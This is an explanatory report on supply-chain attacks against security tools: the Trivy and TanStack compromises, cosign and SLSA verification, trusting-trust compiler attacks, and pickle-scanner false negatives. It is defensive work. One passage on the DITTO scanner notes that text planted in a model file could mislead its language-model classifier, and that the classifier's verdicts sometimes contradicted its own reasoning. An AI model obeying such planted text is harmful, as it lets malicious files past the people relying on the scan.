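After the Trivy attack, users needed to know which older releases they could keep. Version 0.69.2 came out before Trivy's maintainers started locking releases, so GitHub published a procedure for checking it with cosign.

The user downloads the Trivy program for Linux and a small companion file, called a bundle, which contains the signature, the certificate and the Rekor entry. The user then runs cosign, specifying that the identity in the certificate must match a pattern covering addresses under github.com/aquasecurity/ and that the identity provider must be GitHub's token service for automated jobs. Cosign checks the signature against the file and the certificate against these two requirements, and prints "Verified OK" if everything matches.

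Cosign needs the expected identity because anyone can obtain a Fulcio certificate. If an attacker alters Trivy and signs it from a personal GitHub account, the signature will match the file, the certificate will be genuine and Rekor will have an entry. Only comparing the signer's identity with Aqua's reveals the problem. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* therefore advises makers to publish their signing identity somewhere prominent that only trusted people can edit. It is best for users to record the identity before an incident, when there is less reason to doubt the page.

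The user next reads the signing time from the log entry. The entry for v0.69.2 gives 1 March 2026 at 19:11 UTC, 18 days before the malicious releases. The container image has six log entries, made within 20 seconds of one another a few minutes later. The time matters because the attacker published v0.69.4 through Aqua's own release job, which evidently signed it as usual, so the identity check alone can't distinguish such a release from a legitimate one.

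The date check works only once investigators know when an attack began, so it could not have warned anyone on 19 March. The 1 March signing of v0.69.2 preceded the known malicious releases, but it came two days after the first theft of a Trivy credential, according to Proulx, while Aqua was still replacing its credentials. The date therefore doesn't rule out that the attacker had access when Aqua built v0.69.2, although GitHub does list that version as safe.

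The identity pattern is also broad, because it accepts a signature from any automated job in any of Aqua's repositories. For program files, the current instructions in Trivy's documentation are narrower and require the exact release job in the Trivy repository and the exact version tag, such as v0.71.0. A signature made through another compromised Aqua repository would fail this check. An old, genuinely signed release renamed to look like the new one would also fail, because its certificate contains the old tag. For container images, the instructions still allow a signature from any job in the Trivy repository.

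Even the narrow rule would probably have accepted v0.69.4, because the altered release job kept its file name and ran under the matching tag. The certificate identifies the job by name and tag, and cosign doesn't check what the job did. Build records and independent rebuilds of a release can provide more evidence.

### Rules, plug-ins and dependencies

Verifying a scanner's program file doesn't verify the detection rules or lists of known vulnerabilities that many scanners download after installation, and these affect the results as much as the program does. In a 2024 discussion on Trivy's GitHub pages, a user reported that the same version of Trivy, 0.56.1, gave a critical warning about an exposed secret for some container build files only when the newest rules had downloaded. When the download failed, Trivy fell back on its built-in rules and the warning disappeared.

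Some updates have only a checksum. VMware's documentation reproduces a 2023 listing for Grype's vulnerability database that gives the download address and the SHA-256 digest side by side. The digest protects against file damage and tampering on the storage server, but anyone who can edit the listing can change both the address and the digest.

ClamAV signs its rule databases. Since version 1.5.0, released in October 2025, its updater has also downloaded a separate signature file for each of the three main databases. If that file is missing, ClamAV falls back on an older signature check based on MD5, a digest method. This check is outdated because researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 digest, but to exploit that, an attacker would have to get ClamAV's makers to sign one of the two files. According to a note from ClamAV's developers, the updater mentions a missing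 signature file only in its detailed debugging log. Administrators can turn on a setting, FIPSCryptoHashLimits, that stops ClamAV from relying on MD5 for signatures. ClamAV should then reject a database that has only the older signature.

An authentic update can still reduce what a scanner detects. In December 2025, ClamAV's maintainers retired old rules they judged no longer useful, and its main database shrank from 163 MB to 85 MB. A company needs a record of the rule version as well as the program version to explain why a file passed in November and failed in January, or the reverse.

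ModelAudit, a model scanner from the AI security company Promptfoo, offers its pickle scanner as a separate package with the detection code built in. New detection code comes in a new version of the package, so checking the package also checks the detection code. ModelAudit's developers publish these packages on PyPI with attestations, which are Sigstore-signed statements about a file. For the main scanner, Promptfoo's *Static scanning library for detecting malicious code, backdoors, and other security risks* lists each file's digest and the repository and job that published it.

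The attestation covers ModelAudit's own package but not the other packages installed with it. The pickle scanner needs no other Python packages, but Promptfoo's recommended installation of the main scanner adds optional components for many model formats, which depend on packages from other publishers. A malicious release of any of these packages could run with the scanner's permissions. A company can reduce the number of publishers it has to trust by installing only the components it needs. It can also set pip, Python's package installer, to require a pinned digest for every package, including indirect dependencies, and pip will then refuse to install any package that does not match.

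Attestations have become easier for publishers to provide because PyPI's official publishing job for GitHub creates them by default, as Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains. Checking them takes users more effort. Instructions from ONNX, the project behind a common model format, tell users to install a separate verification program and state which repository they expect the package to come from. PyPI's *Security model* says that attestations don't replace basic precautions, such as limiting who can start a publishing job.

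Plug-ins and nested components, such as the setup-trivy step inside trivy-action, need checking too. A good way to find them is to list everything a scan downloads while it runs. A test run with the network disconnected will show many of them, because their downloads will fail.

### Flaws in the verifier

Cosign has bugs of its own. One of them, listed in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-22703, affected the check on the Rekor entry. Cosign is supposed to confirm that the entry refers to the same digest, signature and public key as the file being checked. According to the CVE Program's *Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* (2026), a specially prepared bundle could pass with a genuine entry about something else.

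To exploit the flaw, an attacker first had to compromise the maker's identity or signing key, which was already enough to sign a malicious file. The flaw meant the attacker could also hide the signing from a maker who watched the log for unexpected uses of their identity, because the log would have no entry for the malicious file. The catalogue rates the flaw as medium, at 5.5 out of 10.

Cosign's developers fixed the flaw in versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4, in January 2026. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026), it affected version 2 but not version 3 under their default settings. The developers had fixed the same problem before, but a later reorganisation of the code brought it back. They have since added a test for it.

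A separate flaw could make cosign wrongly print "Verified OK". OSV's *CVE-2026-39395* describes how the command for verifying attestations could accept a statement that had malformed contents or was of the wrong type. Versions 2.6.3 and 3.0.6 fix this, so the versions that fixed the log flaw are too old. The flaw matters for Trivy because the older instructions in its documentation for the 0.69 series used that command. The current instructions use a different command, which checks a signature on the file itself.

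Some flaws matter only to organisations that run their own signing service. Docker's *CVE-2026-24122* describes a flaw that could let cosign accept a certificate after the issuing authority's own certificate had expired. Users of the public Sigstore service were unaffected.

Updating cosign may not be enough, since other programs can contain copies of its code. In January 2026, Red Hat opened an entry for the log flaw against the Trivy package in Fedora, a version of Linux. *CVE-2026-22703 trivy* (2026) shows that Red Hat closed the entry in April, when Fedora released Trivy 0.69.3. Red Hat opens such entries on a best-effort basis and leaves maintainers to determine whether the flaw affects their package, so the entry doesn't establish that anyone could exploit the flaw through Trivy.

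### Getting a first trusted copy of cosign

A user can't rely on a newly downloaded copy of cosign to verify itself, because a malicious copy could print "Verified OK". Sigstore's *Installation* describes how to do the first check with other software. The user installs a small TUF client and downloads a file with Sigstore's root keys. From that file, the client follows a chain of signed updates to the current root keys and then fetches the public key for cosign releases. The user then checks the signature on cosign with this key and OpenSSL, a general cryptography program that comes with many operating systems.

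The user now relies on OpenSSL, on the tools that installed the TUF client, and on the connection that delivered the starting root file. That file is the tenth version of Sigstore's root. The user can trace it back to the first version, which keyholders signed in a publicly documented ceremony, but must do part of this by hand because of an incompatible change in the format. Version 3.0.1 of cosign lacks the signature that this procedure needs, so users should choose a later one.

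Some of the guide's own examples use version names that can later point to different code. They install the "latest" TUF client, and the example for GitHub jobs fetches cosign's installer from the main branch of its repository. Given the Trivy attack, naming an exact version of the client and an exact commit of the installer would be wiser.

Installing cosign through a package manager is simpler. Linux distributions such as Arch and Alpine offer it, and their package managers verify it with keys that came with the operating system. The user then trusts the distribution's packagers to have obtained a genuine copy. Cosign also includes Sigstore's root keys, so a malicious copy could include false ones. Debian's *cosign initialize* documents an option to supply a root file obtained separately, which helps if the program is genuine but the user doubts the built-in root.

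Later updates are easier because the trusted copy of cosign can verify its successor by checking that Sigstore's release account signed it. GoLinuxCloud's *Sign and Verify Container Images with Cosign* demonstrates this for version 3.1.2, from July 2026. A company can do the full procedure once, on a machine it trusts, and record the digest of the copy it verified. Its CI runners can then fetch that exact copy from internal storage instead of downloading a verifier from the internet for every job.

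## What does a valid signature leave unproved?

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious package versions under the name of TanStack, an open-source project that makes JavaScript libraries for websites. All had valid signatures, and each included provenance, a signed record of the source and build system that produced a file. The records were accurate because TanStack's own release pipeline had run the attacker's code.

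Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that malicious versions of 42 packages reached npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The security firm Socket counts more than 12 million weekly downloads for one of those packages. The malicious code stole credentials and used them to infect other projects' packages, more than 170 in all, including guardrails-ai. Wiz attributes the campaign to TeamPCP with high confidence.

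### How TanStack's pipeline signed the attacker's code

The attacker did not need a publishing password. According to an analysis by SLSA, a project that sets standards for build systems, the attack combined three weaknesses:

1. TanStack had an automated job that checked how a proposed change would affect the size of its libraries. The job ran code from strangers' proposals with the permissions of TanStack's own repository, so the attacker only had to propose a change.
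2. The attacker's code altered a cache, a store of downloaded components that jobs keep to save time. GitHub let the release job use the same cache.
3. The release job loaded the altered components and ran them. They copied the job's identity token from the machine's memory. Both npm and Sigstore accept this token as proof of which job is making a request, so the attacker could publish packages and sign their provenance as TanStack.

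The release job's tests failed, which should have prevented a release. But the attacker's code published directly to npm without using the job's publishing step.

The provenance gave the correct repository, job and branch, so a user who checked all three would have found nothing wrong. The only oddity was that both runs that published packages had ended in failure. SLSA estimates that an alert for this would have exposed the attack within minutes, though the standard verification tools don't check for it. An attacker whose code let the tests pass would not trigger the alert.

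Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a similar case that followed in August, in which a malicious release of a code-generating tool had valid npm provenance.

### Did SLSA Build Level 3 fail?

SLSA stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Its specification grades build systems by how well they protect the software they produce. SLSA's *Build* defines the levels:

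| Level | Requirement | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 0 | None | Nothing |
| Build Level 1 | Provenance that shows how someone built the package | Mistakes and missing documentation |
| Build Level 2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| Build Level 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

StepSecurity and several others reported that the TanStack packages carried valid Level 3 provenance, which would mean that SLSA's highest build level had failed to stop the attack. SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this route of attack.

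Under Level 2, an attacker who uploads an imitation of a TanStack package from another repository can't produce provenance that points to TanStack's repository. But the platform doesn't have to keep builds apart until Level 3. It must then prevent one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, reaching the platform's secrets (such as the key that signs provenance), or influencing the environment of a later build, all of which the TanStack attacker did.

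The record supports this reply, although it is a convenient one for SLSA, since the defenders of any standard can say after a breach that the system never met it. Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard*, written while version 1.2 of the specification was still a draft, had already singled out the same two Level 3 requirements: fresh isolation for every build, and signing secrets that the build can't reach. Chainguard has an interest in strict standards because it sells software that it builds itself, but it was not explaining away this attack. No one disputes that a job open to strangers shared a cache with the release job, so the platform was not at Level 3.

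The claim that Level 3 would have blocked the attack is also correct, but narrow. SLSA's scope excludes the first weakness, the job that ran strangers' code. Even with a separate cache, the attacker would still have had code running with TanStack's permissions and could have looked for another way in.

To reach Level 3 on GitHub, developers have to call a shared release job instead of writing their own, so they have to trust whoever controls it. If that job had restored its components from the same cache, it would presumably have run the attacker's code too.

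Provenance identifies the build platform, but users have to find out which level it meets. Security companies got this wrong for one of the most widely used registries, so most users probably would too.

Trivy's malicious release shows that no build level protects against malicious release instructions. The attacker could write to Trivy's repository and changed the instructions there. Even a perfectly isolated platform would have carried them out and accurately recorded doing so. According to SLSA, Level 3 doesn't ensure that the source or the build configuration was written with good intentions, and once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted job, no rule about the resulting provenance can repair the damage.

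Version 1.2 of the specification adds a separate set of levels for source code. These cover evidence of how a change entered a project, including who made it and whether anyone reviewed it. Proulx found that the malicious Trivy commit was unsigned and belonged to no branch, so a user who required proof of review would probably have rejected the release. This protection would fail if the account the attacker stole could also approve changes or turn off the review rule.

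StepSecurity and SLSA agree that provenance establishes which pipeline produced a file, but not that the pipeline was doing what its owners intended.

### Was Trivy v0.69.4 validly signed?

The malicious version of Trivy was probably signed, although the main accounts of the attack don't report anyone checking. According to Trivy's documentation, the project signs all its program files and container images with cosign. The malicious version went through the official release job, and GitHub's advisory lists a malicious image tagged "0.69.4-signature". None of the attacker's changes to the release instructions, as Proulx describes them, would have turned signing off.

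The signature's validity is only an inference. An image with "signature" in its tag could contain a signature that fails verification, and neither the advisory nor Proulx mentions running cosign on the malicious files. Aqua has since deleted those files, but an investigator should still be able to check, because the advisory gives their digests and Rekor, Sigstore's public log, keeps its entries permanently. The investigator could look up a digest and read the signer's identity from the certificate.

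The malicious release job also had access to the GPG key for Trivy's Linux packages. Proulx listed the key's passphrase among the exposed secrets and advised treating the key as compromised.

It is less clear whether the attacker copied the key. ramimac's timeline records that the attacker added secret-stealing jobs to three other Aqua repositories on the evening of 19 March, but not which secrets those jobs took. Aqua later reset all its credentials, which should have included this key.

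A stolen GPG key would also defeat the date check that helped users of Trivy v0.69.2. Sigstore's log supplies the signing time for a cosign signature, whereas a GPG signature records whatever time the signer's computer is set to. Someone with the key could sign a malicious package today and date it to 2024.

### Comparing a release with an independent build

All the checks so far rely on the pipeline that made the release. Another approach is to rebuild the program elsewhere from the same source and compare the results.

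The comparison is simple if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, tools and instructions always produce the same bytes. Many builds are not reproducible. A compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) may insert the current time or the name of the folder it ran in, and files may be packed in a different order on each machine. Two builds then have different digests even if nobody tampered with either. Developers have to remove these variations before a mismatch can count as evidence of tampering.

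A reproducible build would have exposed the tampering in the TanStack packages. The malicious components came from the poisoned cache, not the project's source, so a clean build elsewhere would have produced a different file. The same is true of Trivy v0.69.4, if its build is reproducible, because the release job fetched the malicious code from the attacker's server. In both cases, someone would have had to compare the files before users installed the release.

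Comparing builds can't reveal malicious code that is in the source itself. The attacker prepared such a version of Trivy, v0.70.0, which ramimac traces to a commit that changed four of Trivy's own source files, including the main one. Every honest build of that commit would have contained the attacker's changes, and the builds would have matched.

Accounts conflict on whether a v0.70.0 tag ever existed. According to GitHub's advisory, the code reached a branch but nobody pushed a release or a tag. Proulx and ramimac record that aqua-bot deleted a v0.70.0 tag at 17:51 UTC on 19 March, eight minutes after the v0.69.4 tag appeared. The deletion is in GitHub's public event data, so the tag probably existed briefly. The commit is dated 16 March, which ramimac takes as a hint that the attacker had access before the 19th. The date is weak evidence, because whoever makes a commit can choose its date,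 and the attacker forged other dates.

#### Independent rebuilders

Most users won't build software themselves, but they can get it from a rebuilder, an organisation that compiles the published source on its own machines and distributes the result. Even if the build isn't reproducible, these users avoid anything the original build pipeline added to the software.

Chainguard's *Secure-by-default* explains that the company's automation noticed Trivy v0.69.4, built it from source and produced a clean image. Chainguard withdrew the image on 20 March anyway, because other security tools had begun to flag anything with that version number. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but Homebrew's experience supports it. Homebrew also compiled clean source. Its automation proposed v0.69.4 at 18:05 UTC on 19 March, and the project accepted it about 90 minutes later.

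A rebuilder would also have stopped the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026. Chainguard notes that these releases had no matching source to build from.

Neither rebuilder noticed in advance that anything was wrong with v0.69.4. They escaped because the malicious code was in a part of the process they didn't use. If the attacker had released v0.70.0 instead, the same automation could have compiled the malicious source and distributed it within hours. A rebuilder's pipeline can also be attacked, and its users have to trust it instead of the original.

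#### Building from source

A company can also compile a scanner itself, so that it doesn't have to trust the rebuilder. This would have protected it against v0.69.4, but against v0.70.0 only if someone on its staff had read the changes first.

How the company builds the scanner matters. The commit behind v0.69.4 contained clean program source alongside the altered release instructions. Homebrew used its own recipe, but a company that copied the repository and ran Aqua's release job would have downloaded the malicious files, as Aqua's machines did. Building from source also brings in the scanner's dependencies, and any malicious dependency would end up in the finished program, so the company still needs a list of pinned digests for them.

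### Waiting before adopting a new version

A company can instead set a waiting period, so that its update tool ignores each new version until it has been public for, say, seven days. This gives other people time to find the problem first.

Most of the malicious releases described so far, including Trivy v0.69.4 and the LiteLLM versions of March 2026, were available for a few hours at most. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that an outside researcher detected the TanStack attack within 20 to 26 minutes, and that the maintainers marked the versions as unsafe within the hour. Waiting one day before installing a new release would have been enough to avoid the malicious version in each of these cases.

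An update tool can replace a pinned digest with an attacker's, depending on what it counts as new. *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (Sharma, 2026) describes a case at k8gb, an open-source project that distributes traffic between clusters of servers. The update tool Renovate detected a new digest for trivy-action and proposed replacing k8gb's pinned digest with it. The new digest identified the attacker's commit, and the project's next scan contacted the attacker's server.

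K8gb had pinned the component, but its own automation, Renovate, updated the pin to a new commit. A waiting period would have prevented this if Renovate had counted from the day it first detected that commit rather than from the version's release date, because the attacker had moved old tags.

Waiting also fails if nobody notices the attack before the wait ends. A seven-day wait would not have stopped the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program found on most Linux systems. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it in 2024, about five weeks after the release of the first version that contained it.

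Some critics of waiting periods object that if everyone waits, nobody is left to discover the attack. The TanStack case is partial evidence against this, since an outside researcher found the problem by inspecting new packages. In the Trivy case, however, StepSecurity's monitoring software raised its alerts in projects that had already run the malicious code. If everyone waited, such alerts would come later.

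#### The cost when an update fixes a flaw

Delaying updates leaves known flaws in place. Picklescan's maintainers released fixes on 2 September 2025, but a company that waits seven days before updating would have kept using the faulty version until 9 September. During that week, anyone could compare the public fixes with the old code to learn what the old scanner missed.

Whether waiting to install updates is worthwhile depends on whether malicious updates or attacks on unpatched flaws are more common. Suppose a company installs 1,000 updates and waits a week before each. One update is malicious, and someone exposes it within the week, so waiting prevents one incident. Twenty others each fix one serious flaw. If attackers have a 2% chance of using each flaw against the company during the extra week, waiting causes 0.4 incidents on average, so it is worthwhile. If the chance is 10%, waiting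 causes two incidents on average, so updating at once is better. This calculation treats all incidents as equally bad. A malicious release is probably worse than a week of weaker detection for a scanner that runs beside a company's access keys, but the opposite may be true for an isolated scanner with no keys.

If security fixes are exempt from the wait, an attacker can skip it by calling a malicious update a fix. The message on the malicious Trivy commit began with "fix" and described a correction to the way the project pinned a component. It is safer for a person to approve each exception after confirming the flaw through a source that the scanner's makers don't control, such as the researchers who found it. The company can also reduce its exposure during the wait. In the picklescan case, it could have stopped accepting new pickle files for a week.

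### When the compiler itself is corrupted

Rebuilding a program and comparing the copies assumes that the compiler has not been compromised. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, why this is hard to establish.

Thompson described a C compiler that he had altered in two ways. When it compiled Unix's login program, it inserted a hidden password he could use. When it compiled a new version of the C compiler, it inserted both alterations there. After compiling the altered source once, he could restore the original, and anyone who read the source of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong. Each new compiler built with the corrupted one would still be corrupted.

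Reading source code therefore can't rule out this kind of attack, and neither can a reproducible build. If ten rebuilders all use the same corrupted compiler, they will produce identical malicious files. The same argument applies to scanners such as Trivy, which is written in Go. The Go compiler is itself a Go program, compiled with an earlier Go compiler.

Attacks on compilers are rarer than credential theft, but they do happen. In 2009, antivirus companies found Induc, a virus that altered the programming tools for the Delphi language so that programs built with them also carried the virus.

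David A. Wheeler developed an answer called diverse double-compiling, first in a 2005 paper and then in his 2009 doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It tests whether a compiler's program file really corresponds to its source, with the help of a second, unrelated compiler. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was built from its own source by an identical copy of itself, and the test has three steps:

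1. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result has different bytes from the suspect program, because the two compilers generate code differently. But if the second compiler is honest, the result behaves as the source prescribes.
2. The tester uses this result to compile the same source again. The output is now what an honest copy of the suspect compiler would produce from its own source.
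3. The tester compares that output with the suspect program. If the suspect is honest, the two files are identical, byte for byte. If it contains hidden code that isn't in the source, they differ.

Before starting, the tester has the suspect compiler compile its own source and checks that the output is identical to the compiler itself. If it isn't, a mismatch in the third step could have a cause other than tampering, such as using the wrong version of the source.

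Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, a large and widely used C compiler. Another was a small Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted in earlier work, and the test detected the corruption.

The proof depends on several assumptions. The second compiler must not contain hidden code that affects how it compiles the suspect compiler's source. It may have other bugs or malicious code, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways to escape detection. Using an old compiler from a different company makes that less likely. The second compiler must also be able to compile the suspect compiler's source, which can be a problem if that source uses unusual language features. The suspect compiler must be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. The tester must also trust the computer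 and operating system that run the test, and the program that compares the files.

A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source. If someone had written the password openly into the source, both files would contain it and the test would pass. Someone still has to read the source, but after a match they can rely on what they read.

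## How far can a clean verdict be relied on?

A scanner can pass a dangerous file even if nobody has tampered with the scanner, its source code or its compiler. A clean verdict means only that the scanner recognised nothing dangerous in the parts of the file it could read. Pickle scanners look for code that would run when the file loads, so their verdict doesn't cover a model's chat template or its answers.

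A dangerous file that a scanner reports as clean is a false negative. The best-documented cases involve picklescan, an open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses. By late June 2026, stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan*, a page that collects vulnerability records, listed 22 picklescan flaws, seven from 2025 and 15 from 2026. The increase is partly due to late publication, since nine of the 15 affect only versions that the maintainer had already replaced in 2025. Version 1.0.4, released on 2 March 2026, fixes all 22.

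### Three causes of false negatives in picklescan

A scanner can read a file differently from the program that later loads it. Some PyTorch files contain a fixed number that identifies their format. According to GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026), Picklescan looked for this number in a listing of the file's instructions, while PyTorch ran the instructions to get it. Picklescan could therefore miss malicious code in a file that PyTorch would load. Picklescan 1.0.3 fixes this, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53875* (2026).

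The scanner's list of forbidden functions can be incomplete. Picklescan 1.0.3 did not block at least seven modules in Python's standard library that can run commands directly. GitLab's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (2026) notes that it reported no issues in files that used them. Version 1.0.4 fixes this, according to Snyk's *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs Affecting picklescan package* (2026). Judging by their descriptions, 13 of the 22 flaws are gaps of this kind. Each fix adds the missing names, but Trail of Bits points out that a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library.

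A scan that ends in an error can also count as clean. One of the three flaws JFrog found, fixed in version 0.0.31, caused this problem. Many PyTorch files are ZIP archives, which store a checksum for each item inside. When a checksum was wrong, picklescan failed with an error and returned no results, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-10156* (2025). PyTorch often skips the check and loads the file anyway. An automated job that only looked for reported dangers would have found none and let the file through. Blocking every file whose scan failed would have prevented this.

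Picklescan has had the same kinds of flaws more than once. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four flaws that the maintainer had fixed by version 0.0.23, in March 2025. One was that picklescan relied on file extensions to decide what to scan, and another was that an inconsistent archive made it crash. The flaws JFrog reported that June included a new one in how picklescan handled file extensions and another in how it handled damaged archives. The earlier fixes had closed specific gaps without removing the underlying cause, so version 1.0.4 probably has undiscovered flaws of the same kinds.

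### How often scanners are wrong

Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle models. ModelScan compares a file's imports with a forbidden list. ModelTracer, a dynamic analysis tool, loads the file and watches for forbidden actions. PyTorch's default loader and PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, are restricted loaders that work from permitted lists.

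| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Forbidden actions | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One permitted list for all models | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | A permitted list for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

Five of the nine models that ModelScan missed used functions that weren't on its list. Three loaded more content as they ran, which static analysis couldn't detect, and ModelScan stopped reading the last one before the end of the file. ModelTracer missed so many because it doesn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

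Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a newer and larger test in *DITTO*, published in October. They collected 959 harmless and 92 malicious models and compared three existing scanners with their own scanner, DITTO. The paper's error rates exclude files that a scanner failed to scan. The last column below adds them back, using the paper's results for each group of files, to show how many malicious models would have got through if a failed scan counted as clean.

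| Scanner | Models scanned (of 1,051) | False positives | False negatives | Malicious models not flagged, including failed scans (of 92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 16 (17.4%) |
| picklescan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 7 (7.6%) |
| Fickling, default list | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 10 (10.9%) |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% | 0 |

Picklescan's false-negative rate of 0% is correct but easy to misread, because it excludes models that the tool failed to scan. Picklescan flagged all 85 malicious models that it could scan, but it could not scan the other seven.

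Qin and colleagues gathered part of this collection at an earlier stage of the study, when they ran the three existing scanners on 685 harmless pickle files that had no valid scan result on Hugging Face. ModelScan completed 69.5% of them and raised no false alarms. Picklescan completed 98.4% and flagged 22.8% of those, and Fickling completed 99.6% and flagged 99.4%. The researchers also wrote two attacks that exploit a little-used feature of the pickle format. ModelScan completed its scans of both attack files and reported them as clean, so a completed scan doesn't show that the scanner interpreted the file correctly.

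Nice (2026), in *Detecting AI Pickling*, a study for the security training organisation SANS, asked whether a company could use static analysis to decide which models to admit to its internal store. Nice prepared clean and altered models in three storage formats and ran four static tools on them: picklescan, ModelScan, Fickling and pickletools (a Python module that lists a pickle file's instructions). The tools could detect the inserted code, but some flagged too many harmless models and others missed altered models in particular formats. Nice concludes that a pass-or-fail rule based on a single tool is brittle.

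All three studies found that existing scanners make both kinds of error, but the exact percentages are less reliable than they appear in the tables. Of the 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues used, other researchers' scanners had already found 82 on Hugging Face. Attacks that no scanner has ever caught can't appear in such a collection, so real miss rates are probably higher. Qin and colleagues reused almost the whole set, so the two results for ModelScan aren't independent. They also inspected one of the supposedly malicious models, ran it in a sandbox, and found that it was harmless. Each team also tested its own tool on a collection it had assembled.

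#### What a perfect score proves

DITTO and the two restricted loaders missed nothing, but each was tested on fewer than 100 malicious models. A scanner that misses 3% of dangerous files still has a just under 5% chance (0.97^100) of catching 100 in a row. A perfect score on 100 files leaves a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the true miss rate, because a higher rate would produce at least one miss in more than 95% of such tests.

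Dividing three by the number of test files gives nearly the same bound. The bound is 3.2% for DITTO's 92 files and 3.5% for the 84 files used to test the restricted loaders. Lowering it to 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 malicious files with no misses. The calculation also assumes that the test files are a random sample of the dangerous files the scanner will process in use, but a collection of already detected attacks is not such a sample.

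### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

When a file uses a function nobody has considered, a forbidden list lets it through and a permitted list blocks it. This is why both restricted loaders stopped every malicious model in the test but also blocked so many harmless ones.

Trail of Bits built a list of permitted imports for Fickling from 3,000 pickle files in Hugging Face's most popular repositories. It added an import only if the import could not run code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other Python objects, or start loading another pickle. In the firm's own test, the list caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the harmless ones.

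This seems to contradict Qin and colleagues, who found that Fickling flagged 99.5% of harmless models, but they tested a different list. Fickling's default list permits only a few functions built into Python, whereas Trail of Bits tested the longer list for machine learning, which users have to turn on. A company that installs Fickling and keeps the default will therefore get results much closer to those of Qin and colleagues. Trail of Bits' 99% figure is also probably favourable, because the harmless test files came from the same website as the files used to build the list. The malicious test files were copies of those harmless files with attacks inserted.

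How many harmless models a permitted list blocks depends on which libraries a company uses. All 95 harmless models that PyTorch's loader rejected came from four of the 16 libraries in the test: flair (text), PyAnnote (speech) and two generations of YOLO (image recognition). The loader rejected every model from these four. In their wider survey of popular pickle-only repositories, Kellas and colleagues found that those containing a model the loader would reject had 79.6 million downloads a month.

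PickleBall reduces this drawback by making a separate list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions a model of that type needs, which takes a median of 14 seconds, and permits only those. If a model refers to any other function, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if the model uses the placeholder. This was enough for 17 of the 18 flair models but only 19 of the 63 YOLO models.

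JFrog, whose own scanner has a research team behind it, defends forbidden lists. It argues that strict permitted lists delay work and encourage developers to bypass security checks, and that a forbidden list works well if a research team maintains it. The point about bypassing is sound, since flair is one of the libraries that turn off PyTorch's restriction. But when a permitted list is wrong, a model doesn't load and somebody complains, while an error in a forbidden list can go unnoticed for years. A company can limit the complaints by loading the models the permitted list accepts and having a person review the rest.

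A restricted loader has another advantage over a scanner because it both checks and loads the file. It can't read the file one way when checking and another way when loading, and an error stops the load. The remaining risks are a flaw in the loader itself and an attack that combines permitted functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues know of no such combination attack on these loaders, but they leave open whether one is possible.

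Refusing pickle files altogether is also becoming easier. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. The March 2025 figure of 44.9% included older repositories.

#### Judging how a file uses a function

Both kinds of list identify functions by name, but some functions have both legitimate and malicious uses. YOLO models use getattr, a built-in Python function that fetches a named part of an object, to rebuild themselves, and attackers can use it too. In Qin and colleagues' sample, Hugging Face had labelled 21 files "unsafe". All 21 were harmless, but all three existing scanners flagged every one. Most were YOLO models that used getattr in the ordinary way.

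DITTO tries to tell the uses apart. It starts the same loading function the user would, so that it finds the same pickle instructions, and then simulates them instead of carrying them out. Wherever an instruction would import, call or change something sensitive, DITTO records a placeholder. It then discards the routine steps, which shortens the record by almost 90% on average. A language model uses the rest to classify whether the file only rebuilds a model or does something else.

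The results depend heavily on that language model. With the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DITTO missed no malicious models but raised 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven of those, the language model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly simple demonstrations of an attack, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once and DITTO still caught the attack, but a single attempt is weak evidence. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, against a quarter of a second or less for the others, but the delay matters little to a company that adds a few models a week.

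### What the error rates mean for a single file

A company that reads a scan result wants to know how likely the file is to be dangerous. The answer depends on the scanner's error rates and also on how common dangerous files are. Suppose that one file in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the scanner misses 10% of dangerous files and flags 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 files, the results would be:

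| | Alarm | Clean verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous files | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless files | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
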